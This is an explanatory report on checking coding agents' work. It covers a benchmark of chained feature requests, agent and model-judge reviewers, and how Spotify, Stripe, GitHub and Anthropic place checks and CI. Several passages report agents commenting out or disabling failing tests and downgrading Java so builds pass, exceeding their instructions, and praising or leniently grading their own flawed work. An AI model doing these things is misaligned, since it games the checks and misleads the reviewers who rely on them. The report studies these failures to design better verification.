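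Agents' code might also be hard to build on even when it works. To test this, the researchers had each model retry its requests until its code passed the hidden tests. The model then attempted the next request eight times on its own verified code and eight times on the developers' code from the same point in the project. Across eleven models, success was only about 1 point lower on the agent's code, with differences ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. This comparison covers only the points where a model's own code passed, so it may miss the cases where agents' code is hardest to extend.

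Correct code can also become harder to change in ways that tests don't reveal. TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality* describes an early version of SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs. Redundant code increased in 89.8% of runs, and in 80% of runs, more of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already too complex. The code of 20 projects that people maintained stayed comparatively stable. This is compatible with Cuadron and Gupta's finding, because they measured whether the next request succeeded and compared the two kinds of code after at most 14 requests. Untidy code might only start to cause failures later, or it might make each change take more work without making it fail.

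Whether anyone had verified the code mattered much more than who had written it. For five models, the researchers returned to points where the model had submitted wrong work and let it continue without comment. On average, the models then failed the next request's tests 18 percentage points more often than they did after verified work.

Some of that difference arose because the requests that follow a failure tend to be harder, so three of the models attempted the same requests on the developers' code. The table gives the share of next requests that failed their own tests.

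| Model | After verified work | After an unnoticed failure | Same requests, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The last two columns give the fairer comparison, in which an unnoticed failure raised the failure rate by about 9 percentage points for Claude Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. Harder requests account for about half of Claude Fable 5's apparent effect, and chance could explain the rest, since the 95% interval runs from −2 to 20 points. The harm is clear for the other two models. The attempts on the developers' code began in new conversations, while the others continued an old one, but this probably matters little, because three models did no better when they restarted in a new conversation on the same broken code.

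### Why old faults stay

Agents rarely fixed an old fault unless told about it. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in the chains, only 27% passed again, usually one or two requests later.

Many of the faults were in features that had once worked. In 44% of the chains that failed, the first failure included a broken existing test. In 38.5%, the first failure broke existing tests while every test for the new request passed. A check that tested only the new feature would have accepted the changes in that 38.5%.

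One such failure occurred in Cleo, a library for writing command-line programs. The eighth request asked for three labels that a programmer can put above a function, each of which had to turn the function into a command even when used alone. GPT-5.6 did this correctly. The ninth request, made in a new conversation, asked for a way to use the three labels together. GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve, found that the labels dated from the latest commit, and concluded that there was none. It then changed two of the labels so that they no longer created a command on their own. All 41 of the project's visible tests for that part of the program passed, but two hidden tests from the eighth request failed, and they kept failing to the end of the chain.

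GPT-5.6 could have caught this fault if the tests for the eighth request had been in the project. In ordinary development they usually would be, because programmers commit tests with the feature. The benchmark keeps them hidden and tells agents not to modify tests, so the projects don't build up a test suite that could catch later faults.

An early version of the comparison between agents' and developers' code shows how much this matters. In it, the agents could see the hidden tests from requests that had already passed, but not those for the next request. The two models with reliable data, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, passed the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often than when those tests were hidden. Since both models already passed more than 92% of requests without them, the visible tests prevented more than half of the remaining failures. The tests may also have helped by revealing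 names and conventions that later requests relied on.

### What one message is worth

The researchers then ran the chains again. This time, if any hidden test from the requests so far was failing, they told the agent before the next request that verification had failed and asked for a repair, without describing the fault. The agent had one round to make the repair, in a new conversation that contained the old request and the failure message.

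The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained 22 points and GPT-5.6 only 1, and for three of the ten models the gain could be due to chance. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which a working test broke, by 3 to 9 points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the agent having to rediscover how its code worked before repairing it.

The repair rounds took 47 to 294 model calls per chain. The median number of calls for a whole chain rose less, by 8% to 35%, probably because a few chains needed many repairs.

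A successful repair removed most of the risk to the next request. In a related experiment that continued the original conversation, Claude Fable 5 failed 3.8% of next requests when the earlier work had been right from the start, 5.7% after a successful repair, and 22.7% after an unsuccessful one. Part of the difference between successful and unsuccessful repairs may be that faults that are easier to repair also do less harm.

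Telling the agent which tests had failed helped more than repeating that something was wrong. Complete results exist for two models in each setting:

| Model | Conversation | Repaired after one bare rejection | Repaired after up to four bare rejections | Repaired after one message naming the failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Original | 30.0% | 47.6% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Original | 31.1% | 52.6% | 46.8% |
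| Claude Opus 5.5 | New | 16.8% | 28.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | New | 12.6% | 14.4% | 37.1% |

When the agent still had the conversation in which it wrote the code, it repaired about as many faults after one message naming the failed tests as after three bare rejections. In a new conversation, it repaired far more faults after one message with names than after even four bare rejections. A name can tell the agent where to look. In the Cleo example, the two failing tests were called "test_argument_decorator" and "test_option_decorator", after the two labels that no longer worked alone. But the agent also made larger changes when it was given the names. In new conversations, it broke a working test in 12% to 13% of repair rounds with named tests, compared with 5% to 7% of rounds after a bare rejection.

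An employee at the shop who sees two charges should therefore tell the agent exactly that, because a vague report like "The payment feature is wrong" might lead to several rounds of guessing.

### Rejecting work that was correct

An outside check can also reject correct work. To measure the harm this does, the researchers had GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra work through 100 chains, each in one continuous conversation. The agents received the rejection message after every failed submission and after some correct ones chosen at random.

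GPT-5.6 completed 58% of the chains when the system rejected one correct submission in ten, compared with 60% when it rejected only wrong work. GPT-6 Astra completed 64% in both cases. The completion rate fell by at most 2 points in this sample, but with 100 chains, a true drop of 7 to 9 points is still possible.

When the system rejected half of the correct submissions, completion fell to 47% and 53%, not far above the 44% and 49% that the same models achieved without an outside check. About a third of all model calls then went into repairing work that was already correct.

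After a false alarm, the agents changed their code in about 98% of cases or more, and the changes broke correct work only about 1.5% of the time. False alarms were riskier for some models when each repair began in a new conversation. With one correct submission in ten rejected, these false alarms led the agent to break a working test in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases, depending on the model.

### Can another agent send the message?

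A second agent would be a convenient source for such a message, so the researchers had each of the ten models review 2,180 implementations. Half were wrong, and each of these had a correct counterpart that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. The reviewers could run the code and write tests for it.

Seven of the models were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations and rejecting few correct ones. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations, but they still accepted 40% to 55% of the wrong ones. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 19% of the pairs.

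The strict reviewers reject correct work at close to the rate at which random false alarms cancelled most of the benefit of an outside check. A gate that followed their verdicts would also let through about half of the wrong work, so it would probably do no better than having no reviewer.

Those three models were more lenient with their own code without judging it more accurately. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models', and also rejected fewer of their own correct ones. A team that uses one of these models to write code would get a stricter reviewer by choosing a different model to review it, but would still need a better way to tell which rejections are right.

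These results are much worse than those of Sion and April's fresh sessions, which worked from short, precise specifications. The faults in the review experiment were probably also harder to find, since the agent that wrote the code had already missed them.

### A team without hidden tests

The outside check in these experiments was a set of tests written by developers who had already built the feature. A team that asks for a new feature seldom has such tests. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, from the data company Snowflake, describes the same approach on a much larger codebase of 17 million lines, mostly in Java and C++. Snowflake took 65 changes that its engineers had already merged and scored agents with the tests that shipped with those changes. This helps the company compare agents, but it can't check a new feature, because nobody has written the tests for it yet.

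Cuadron and Gupta estimate that running the hidden tests cost about a tenth of a cent in computing per check, and the typical check took 16 to 17 seconds. The estimate excludes the cost of writing and maintaining the tests, which a team would have to pay for.

Any team can get part of the protection by committing tests with each accepted feature and running them all on every later change. This would catch many changes that break existing behaviour, such as the one in Cleo. It wouldn't catch the 56% of first failures in which only the new behaviour was wrong. For those, Cuadron and Gupta recommend that users run or try a feature before asking for another that depends on it.

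The experiments don't show how well that advice works, since no people took part. Agents got the rejection message after every failure that the hidden tests detected. The experiments also rejected some correct work at random to test how agents respond to false alarms, but none tested a checker that misses faults. For example, a person who tries the shop's new payment page by pressing "Pay" only once will miss the second charge. If users noticed half of the failures, the gain would probably be closer to 4 points than to 8, though that is only a guess.

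It is also unclear how often people leave agents to work like this. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Titov, 2026) covers 4,782 agent sessions from software engineers using JetBrains programming tools. Only 33% of the sessions had three or more messages from the user, and these mixed requests for code with questions, planning and review. Twenty unchecked changes in one sitting are therefore probably rare. But faults stay in the project after a session ends, so several short sessions over a month could accumulate them in the same way, particularly if different people start the sessions and each assumes that somebody else has checked the earlier work.

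### How far the results reach

The projects in the benchmark are all in Python, and many are small. The median project had 424 lines of code when its first chain began. Each chain has 20 requests. About 73% of the requests after the first used something that an earlier request had introduced, but the longest sequence of such dependencies in a typical chain was six requests, so an early fault may be unrelated to many of the later requests.

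Faulty tests may have caused some of the failures. Language models wrote the requests and checked them against the hidden tests, but no people have reviewed them yet. When a model judge re-examined doubtful cases among 4,787 failed requests, it attributed 795 (17%) to tests that demanded more than the request stated or conflicted with it. These labels are uncertain, since two model judges agreed on the exact cause only 55% of the time in an earlier check. But another model or another attempt had passed 96% of the failed requests that started from correct code, so nearly all of those were possible to satisfy. Even if 17% of the "wrong" implementations in the review experiment were acceptable, that would explain only a small part of the lenient reviewers' errors.

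The choice of harness doesn't seem to explain the results. Four models repeated 58 of the chains in three other harnesses, and no model completed more of them than it had in the original harness. Memory of the projects' published code could have helped some models. Three Claude models reproduced 14% to 19% of sampled changes almost word for word, but they didn't do measurably better on the projects they remembered.

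The first version of the study dates from November 2026, and no independent replication is known. *FeatureArc*, by another team, provides some support, since its agents' success rate was about 20 points higher in stages that followed a correct one than in stages overall. That comparison doesn't account for differences in task difficulty, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from faults in earlier stages.

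## How do companies divide checks between the agent and continuous integration?

Spotify, Stripe, GitHub and Anthropic have each described how they check an agent's work, and their methods all differ. The descriptions come from the companies themselves or from reports of their engineers' talks. None includes a control group, so they show what the companies do but not which design works best. Spotify, GitHub and Anthropic also sell the tools they describe, which gives them a reason to report success.

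### How Spotify moved its checks into CI

Spotify built its agent, Honk, to update code across thousands of projects. When the company replaces a shared library, for example, every program that uses it has to change. Scripts used to make these changes, but they couldn't handle the special cases in about 30% of the code, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by two Spotify engineers. Honk took over those cases.

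Part 3 of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes the design as it stood in December 2025. Suppose a team asked Honk to move a Java program to a new version of a library. The change went through six steps:

1. Software around the agent prepared the prompt and started Honk in a container, a closed-off environment with few permissions. Honk could read the code, edit files and call for checks, but it had almost no access to Spotify's other systems.
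2. While it worked, Honk could call a single verification tool, which chose the checks by looking at the project's files. If it found a file called "pom.xml", which belongs to the Java build tool Maven, it ran the Maven checks.
3. The tool returned only the most relevant error messages, or a very short message if everything had passed. Honk didn't need to know the build commands or read long logs.
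4. When Honk tried to finish, a stop hook ran all the relevant checks, whether or not Honk had already called them. If one failed, the user got an error message and no pull request.
5. After the other checks had passed, a separate language model, called the judge, compared the change with the original prompt and could veto it.
6. The surrounding software pushed the code and opened a pull request. CI then ran, and engineers reviewed the change.

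Honk could decide when to request extra checks, but not what they contained. This removes one weakness that Hamdi and colleagues found, where agents tried their code on one or two easy cases and stopped. The checks were still only as thorough as the project's tests.

Spotify could tolerate Honk occasionally failing to produce a pull request. A pull request that failed in CI was more annoying, because an engineer had to decide whether to repair half-finished work. The most serious failure was a pull request that passed CI but did the wrong thing, since reviewers would struggle to spot it among thousands of changes.

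The December design did little about failures that appeared only in CI. The verifiers ran on only one kind of Linux machine, so they couldn't check iPhone apps, which need Apple's operating system. Honk also couldn't act on CI results, though Spotify planned to add this later as a slower "outer loop" around the quick checks.

By March 2026, Honk was using CI before it opened a pull request. ZenML's *Fleet-Wide Autonomous Code Migrations with AI Coding Agents* (2026), a second-hand summary of the same talk, explains why. Honk had worked well on developers' laptops, but some tests failed in its containers for lack of permissions. The team first skipped those tests, which left part of the work unchecked. It then realised that its CI systems already had the machines and permissions to build and test everything.

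Honk now pushes a branch, and a verification service starts a build in whichever CI system the project uses. If the build fails, a language model summarises the errors for Honk, which can try again. InfoQ reports that Honk creates a pull request only after the whole validation passes. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* confirms that Honk can run builds in the company's CI environment on several operating systems.

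The same CI run therefore gives the agent feedback and must pass before a pull request can be opened. On a clean machine, it would expose the missing library in the payment example before a reviewer saw the change. However, Honk has to wait for CI while it works.

Neither version helps much in a project without tests. Part 4 of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes moving data-processing programs to new versions of two heavily used datasets. Most of the projects Honk worked on had no unit tests that ran during the build, so Honk couldn't verify its changes. Spotify still sent out 240 automated pull requests, but the teams that owned the programs had to test the changes by hand before merging. Spotify concluded that it must enforce testing requirements across its projects if agents are to check their own work.

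### A model judge, and why Spotify removed it

Spotify added the judge because some agents did more than the prompt asked, such as reorganising code or disabling flaky tests. InfoQ reports that early agents also switched projects to older versions of Java and commented out failing tests so that the build would pass, and ordinary tests can't catch an agent that disables them.

The judge received only the prompt and the changed lines. Kaddour and colleagues found that models that read code without running it are poor at telling whether it works. But the judge's main job was to spot disabled tests and edits unrelated to the request, which is easier because these are often visible in the changed lines.

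Spotify reports that across thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent corrected course in half of those. Most vetoes came from agents going beyond their instructions.

These figures don't measure the judge's accuracy. Spotify had not evaluated it, so nobody knew how many vetoes were justified or how many bad changes the judge let through. A recovery doesn't prove the veto was right, because an agent may drop a sound edit to satisfy the judge. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, agents changed their code after nearly every false alarm.

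Spotify had removed the judge by the time of the March talk. Its engineers had found the judge too rigid because it blocked valid changes, and as models improved, verification steps in the prompt were enough. This suggests that at least some of the judge's vetoes were wrong, but the engineers didn't say how many.

ZenML's *Scaling AI-Driven Code Automation and Engineering Productivity at Spotify* (2026), another second-hand summary, gives a more favourable figure. It reports that the judge raised Honk's success rate from 20–30% to about 80% in early versions, before the Claude models of late 2025 made the judge unnecessary. The summary doesn't define success, and the increase is hard to reconcile with the vetoes. If the judge vetoed a quarter of sessions and half of those recovered, about one session in eight recovered after a veto, which can't account for a gain of 50 points or more. The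 early agents may have received far more vetoes, or other improvements may have arrived at the same time.

Removing the judge also removed a check that CI can't replace. CI tests the branch as the agent left it, so a test that the agent has commented out won't fail. If a newer model takes the same shortcut, the only safeguards may be the prompt's instructions and a careful reviewer. A script that flags deleted or disabled tests would be more predictable than a judge, although some library updates require changes to the tests.

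### Two rounds of CI at Stripe

Stripe, a payments company, calls its agents minions. They work without supervision, and Stripe merges more than 1,300 of their pull requests each week, according to Part 2 of Stripe's *Minions*. People review these pull requests but write none of the code.

An engineer usually starts a minion by tagging it in a Slack discussion. Within about ten seconds, the minion gets a "devbox", the same kind of remote machine that Stripe's engineers use. The devbox has restricted internet access and no access to real customer data or Stripe's live services, so Stripe can let the minion run commands without asking a person for permission.

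A program called a blueprint controls the order of the work. Some of its steps, such as "Implement task" and "Fix CI failures", start an agent that decides how to proceed. Others, such as "Run configured linters" and "Push changes", are ordinary code and don't involve a model. The minion can't skip the linters because the blueprint runs them. Stripe also finds that fixed steps save tokens and give the agent fewer opportunities to make mistakes.

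According to the first part of Stripe's *Minions*, Stripe's software selects and runs the linters relevant to a change before the code leaves the devbox. This takes less than five seconds, and the minion keeps working until the linters pass. A step like this would have caught the wrong quotation marks in CircleCI's Snake games before CI ran.

The push then starts CI, which selects the relevant tests from more than three million. Running all of them on the devbox would be infeasible. Many tests come with an automatic fix, which Stripe applies without involving the model. If a failure has no automatic fix, Stripe sends it back to the minion, which gets one chance to repair the code before a second push and CI run. If tests still fail, the branch goes back to the engineer who started the minion.

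When the result looks good, that engineer opens the pull request and asks another Stripe engineer to review it, so at least two people have a chance to read the code before it merges. If the result is only partly right, the engineer can give the minion new instructions or finish the work by hand. Reaching the limit ends the automatic attempts, but Stripe doesn't necessarily throw the code away.

Stripe limits CI to two rounds because each run uses tokens, computing power and time, and it expects each further round to help less. It doesn't give the share of changes that pass on the first or second run, so outsiders can't check whether two is the best number. Cuadron and Gupta's results are compatible with Stripe's reasoning, since GPT-5.6 repaired more faults after the first bare rejection than after the next three combined.

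An agent with unlimited attempts can also keep adjusting its code until it happens to pass the tests, which is another argument for a limit, though not one Stripe makes. But a strict limit makes flaky tests a bigger problem, because one random failure can use up half the minion's attempts. Stripe's CI looks for flaky tests and opens a ticket for each one, with a button that starts a minion to fix it.

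Like Stripe, Inkitt limits retries. Its agent handles small, low-risk changes, and its software enforces the retry limit and requires a person's approval before merging, according to InfoQ's *Inkitt Builds a One-Shot PR Creator with Resumable Agent Orchestration* (2026). Spotify advertises that Honk corrects its errors "within a set number of iterations" but doesn't give the number.

### Approval before CI on GitHub

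GitHub sells its agent, Copilot cloud agent, to teams whose projects and security settings GitHub doesn't control. Copilot works in the background on tasks that users give it. It opens a pull request, pushes its changes and requests a review, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025).

By default, GitHub Actions workflows, the automated scripts that many teams use for CI, don't start when Copilot coding agent pushes changes. Someone first has to click "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project.

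The reason is security, because a workflow may hold passwords or have permission to change the repository, and code that runs inside it may be able to use them. The person who presses the button is deciding whether the code is safe to run, not whether it is correct. GitHub tells users to look especially closely at changes to the workflow files, which Ghaleb found agents sometimes make.

Waiting for approval delays feedback. If Copilot finishes at noon and nobody approves the checks until three o'clock, the team learns about a failing test three hours late. In March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets a repository's administrators skip the approval. GitHub warns that this may allow unreviewed code to gain write access to the repository. The risk is much smaller for a team whose workflows have no secrets and few permissions.

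Copilot makes further changes only when somebody with write access mentions it in a comment, so other people can discuss the pull request without accidentally instructing it. A reviewer can also push corrections directly to Copilot's branch.

Some repositories require approvals before merging. According to GitHub's *Review Copilot's changes*, if Copilot asks a user for a review, that user's approval doesn't count towards the requirement, so someone else has to approve the change. Without this rule, an employee could ask Copilot for a change and then approve it alone. Spotify, by contrast, lets the engineers who lead some migrations approve their own agent's pull requests.

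### An evaluator that uses the application

CI usually runs tests that somebody has already written. In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's experiments with an evaluator agent that instead tries out the finished product. The system builds new, working applications from a short request. The account doesn't include a CI run or a merge, so it describes a way to check an agent's work but not the whole process of adding that work to an existing product.

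A planner, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator share the work. In one trial, the engineer asked in one sentence for a program for making retro video games. The planner turned this request into a specification with 16 features, divided into ten stages. Before each stage, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two agents revised it until they agreed. One stage had 27 criteria for the level editor.

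The generator then wrote the code, assessed its own work and handed it to the evaluator. The evaluator operated the running application through a browser, clicking buttons as a user would, and tested the server's responses and the contents of the database. It graded each stage on functionality, visual design, code quality and product depth. If any score fell below the threshold, the stage failed and the generator received a detailed list of faults to repair.

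Anthropic separated the two roles because agents tended to praise their own work, even when a person could easily see it was mediocre. The problem was worst for matters of taste, such as visual design, but agents also showed poor judgement on tasks with verifiable results.

The separate evaluator was lenient too. In early runs, it found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed less obvious bugs. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading was reasonable. Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. Even the improved evaluator missed faults in features that it hadn't tested thoroughly.

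The full design cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced a game the engineer could play, although a wall too high to jump over blocked the way. The comparison covers only one run of each, and the planner had also asked for a much more ambitious program, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the improvement or the cost came from the evaluator.

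More rounds of evaluation didn't always produce a better result. In related experiments on web design, the generator and evaluator went through 5 to 15 rounds, and the scores generally rose. But the engineer regularly preferred a version from a middle round over the final one.

Anthropic removed parts of the design as its models improved. An earlier version restarted the conversation from time to time because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it thought it was running out of space. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer dropped the restarts. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer also dropped the separate stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the run.

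The engineer first cut many parts at once, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. The engineer kept the planner because the generator built a less complete application without it.

The simplified version took about four hours and $124 in tokens to build a music production program. The evaluator still found important gaps. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button changed appearance but didn't record sound. Anthropic concluded that the evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is beyond what the current model can do reliably by itself. Several models have since succeeded Claude Opus 4.6, so the tasks that justify an evaluator have probably become harder.

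The generator and the evaluator both start from the planner's specification, so a mistake in it affects both. Anthropic kept technical detail out of the specification for this reason, but that does not help when the planner has misunderstood what the user wants.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Who starts the checks | Where they run | What the agent gets back | What can stop the change |
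|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify, December 2025 | The agent, then the harness when the agent tries to finish | The agent's environment, with CI after the pull request | Short error messages and the judge's vetoes | A failed check or a veto before the pull request, then CI and review |
| Spotify, from March 2026 | A verification service, after the agent pushes a branch | The company's CI systems | A summary of the failures | A failed CI build before the pull request, then review |
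| Stripe | The blueprint for linters, and each push for CI | The devbox for linters, and CI for tests | Failures that have no automatic fix | A second failed CI run, which hands the work to an engineer, then review |
| GitHub's Copilot | A person, unless an administrator has turned off the approval | GitHub Actions | Comments that mention Copilot, from people with write access | No approval to run CI, a failed required check or a missing review |
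| Anthropic's three agents | The harness, after each stage or near the end | The running application | A detailed list of faults | In the staged version, a score below any threshold |

Spotify and Stripe both run CI before an engineer reviews the change. This may waste computing time, but it saves reviewers from reading code that doesn't build. By default, GitHub involves a person earlier, because running code that nobody has read in the project's own workflows may be unsafe. Teams can avoid choosing between safety and reviewers' time by giving CI only the permissions it needs for testing.

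CI at Spotify and Stripe mostly relies on the project's existing tests. This suits the work Spotify built Honk for, because a program should usually behave the same after a library update, and the existing tests can show whether it does. New behaviour is harder to check, because the agent has to write new tests, or a person or an evaluator has to try the feature.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

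Honk took about three months to reach its first 1,000 merged pull requests as a large-scale system, according to ZenML. By March 2026, Spotify was merging that many every ten days. Its engineers said that reviewing pull requests had replaced writing code as the bottleneck. Spotify later reported that engineers and agents across the company were producing 76% more pull requests.

Spotify let some engineers approve their own migrations and built an inbox that helps reviewers decide which pull requests to read first. It was also considering merging documentation changes automatically. Its main long-term plan is to make its projects more alike, so that agents make fewer mistakes and reviewers have fewer special cases to consider.

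Spotify merges many simple maintenance changes without review. Its automated system has merged more than 2.5 million pull requests over several years, most of them with no person involved. That total includes changes made by ordinary scripts, so it isn't evidence that agents' code is safe to merge without review. Teams could leave gaps in their tests when they reviewed every change themselves, but ZenML reports that automatic merging made thorough tests essential.

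By October 2026, the number of changes Spotify merged each month had more than doubled, and the company was reviewing its quality controls, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). It changed its testing, its monitoring of live services, and its ability to undo a release. The last two help only after a fault has passed every check before the merge.

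## When is a second run worth its cost and delay?

Machine time is usually the cheapest part of running an agent's tests again. The agent also uses tokens to read error messages and attempt repairs, people and agents wait for the results, and tests that fail on correct code create more work.

### Machines and tokens

At the prices in GitHub's *Actions runner pricing* in August 2026, ten minutes of tests cost 6 cents on a 2-core Linux machine, 10 cents on a 2-core Windows machine and 62 cents on a Mac. GitHub rounds every job up to a whole minute, so a team that splits its tests into 20 jobs of 20 seconds pays for 20 minutes but uses less than seven. A 64-core Linux machine costs 27 times as much per minute as a 2-core one, but if the tests divide well among its cores, the team gets the result much sooner for about the same money.

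Most CI runs are short. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) covers 28.7 million workflows that ran on its CI service in September 2025. The median workflow took 2.2 minutes and the mean was 9.9. Many of these workflows probably test very little. Bowley, in *More code, less delivery*, points out that the average for the top 5% of teams is only six seconds.

Tokens can cost more than machines. CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) estimates that shipping an agent's change costs $25: $13 for the text the model reads, $9 for the text it writes and $3 for machines. The estimate assumes five CI runs per change, about the median on CircleCI's service.

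Waiting for CI makes it more expensive for the agent to reread its context. In CircleCI's example, an agent has 200,000 tokens of context, which the model provider caches for a short time. Rereading the context from the cache costs $0.50 per million tokens, or 10 cents in total. If CI takes five to ten minutes, the cache expires and the agent has to reload it all at $6.25 per million tokens, or $1.25.

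Five such reloads would cost $6.25, less than half of the $13, and CircleCI doesn't itemise the rest. It also counts all five runs as repair rounds, although the last one must have passed and left the agent nothing to repair. CircleCI uses the estimate to sell a product that runs quick checks before the push and, it claims, would lower the cost to $6 per change. The $25 is therefore probably too high for most changes, but a failed run is still much more expensive than a successful one because it leads to a reload and a repair.

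### Failures, real and false

In CircleCI's annual report, 70.8% of workflows on the main branch succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years. By March 2026 the rate had risen to 76.7%. Neither figure measures how often CI catches a faulty change. The consultancy Thoughtworks notes that the report doesn't cover whether builds fail because of the code, the test coverage or the design of the tests.

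After a failure, the median team took 72 minutes to get a successful run again across all branches, and 59 minutes on the main branch. CircleCI calculates that a team making five changes a day would lose another 250 hours a year if its success rate fell from 90% to 70%. That is one extra failure per working day, and it assumes each one takes an hour of somebody's time. The actual loss could be smaller if the person responsible is on a break or an agent does the repair, or larger if a broken main branch holds up several people.

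Some tests are flaky, meaning they can fail for reasons unrelated to the code change. VirtusLab's *Flaky tests, 15-minute feedback, and the hidden tax*, a blog post from a software consultancy, collects figures on them from other companies. At Google, about 16% of tests were flaky, and when a test run after submission went from passing to failing, a flaky test was involved about 84% of the time. Atlassian reported losing more than 150,000 developer hours a year to flaky tests. In Bitrise's data on mobile apps, the share of teams with flaky tests rose from 10% in 2022 to 26% in 2025.

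VirtusLab concludes that tests as flaky as Google's would waste 84 cents of every dollar spent on an agent's rounds of work. That doesn't follow, because the 84% is a share of new failures and most runs may not fail at all. To decide about a gate, a team needs the false-rejection rate *f*, the chance that a correct change fails. If each of *n* tests fails at random with probability *r*, independently of the others, then

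f = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A large test suite needs extremely reliable tests. If a suite has 1,000 tests and each fails at random once in 10,000 runs, 9.5% of correct changes will fail the suite. If each test fails once in 1,000 runs, 63% of correct changes will fail.

The usual remedy is to repeat a failed test and block the change only if it fails again. In the second example, that lowers the false-rejection rate from 63% to about 0.1%. But intermittent faults then get through more easily. If a real fault makes one test fail in 30% of runs, requiring two failures in a row catches it only 9% of the time. Both calculations assume that the two attempts are independent, which isn't true if an overloaded machine causes both failures.

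It is better for the harness or CI to rerun a failed test before reporting the failure to the agent. VirtusLab argues that a developer may recognise a flaky test and ignore it, while an agent tends to assume the code is wrong and edit it. If the test then passes by chance, the agent concludes that its unnecessary edit worked.

People also lose time to builds. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a developer who could produce five pull requests a day complained about "re-queuing my builds, babysitting the pull requests" and handling review comments.

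### Ten minutes in a ten-day wait

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied what happens to pull requests when companies adopt coding agents. Their data cover more than 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains that they used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between companies that adopted the tools at different times. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days.

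A ten-minute CI run is less than 0.1% of 10.48 days. If it finishes while the pull request is waiting for a reviewer, it adds no delay.

But not all of those ten days are review. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, notes that a programmer may open a pull request before it is ready for review, so the time until approval can include some of the programming. A few very slow pull requests can also raise an average a lot. Jellyfish, which supplied the data for Chen and Stratton's study, wrote in a description of an earlier version that pull requests were moving faster. The earlier version covered 500 companies, and the later one reports the effect of agents specifically, which may explain the difference.

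Other studies disagree about whether agents' changes wait longer than people's:

- LinearB, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, found that agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that the data cover 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations.
- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, though the difference was very small.
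- *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests spent less time in review. On average, 34.5% of a project's merged without any human review, compared with 30.5% of people's.

The pull requests that nobody reviews matter most here, because CI may be the longest wait before they merge.

Even when people do review the code, much of the delay seems to come from pull requests waiting for a reviewer, which faster CI would do little to shorten. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their response time rose 3.5-fold, but they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code and their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points.

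When an agent waits for CI inside its working loop, the delay repeats every round. VirtusLab gives the example of an agent that needs 50 rounds to finish a difficult task. It would wait 12.5 hours in total if CI took 15 minutes per round, but only 25 minutes if CI took 30 seconds. The 50 rounds are an assumption, and under Stripe's limit of two CI rounds, 15-minute runs would add up to only half an hour.

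CircleCI attributes the extra cost of waiting for CI to the cache expiring, which is a better explanation than VirtusLab's argument that the agent's context keeps growing. An idle model reads and writes nothing, so waiting alone can't add tokens. The agent's own time costs almost nothing, and its user can start another task while it waits. Delay is mainly a problem when somebody needs the result soon or has to remember what the task was about.

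### Sharing the cost among several changes

Teams can make the second run cheaper by running fewer tests or by testing several changes together.

**Test selection** runs only the tests that a change can affect. The build tool keeps a map of which code each test uses, so a change to the shop's search page wouldn't start the payment tests. VirtusLab reports that selecting and organising tests this way cut one client's test time by 78%, from 9.5 hours to about two. But the map can miss a hidden input, such as a database setting that search and payments share, and CI will then skip a test it should have run.

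For that reason, a team that selects tests should still run the full suite from time to time, perhaps every night. If the nightly run fails after 64 changes, the team can test the version after the 32nd change and keep halving the remaining range. This finds the responsible change in six runs, if there is only one and the test isn't flaky. CircleCI advises teams to run the checks that must block a merge on every push and to schedule the others. At the 20 organisations with the most main-branch runs on its service, schedules and other triggers besides pushes started about a third of CI activity, compared with almost none at the median team.

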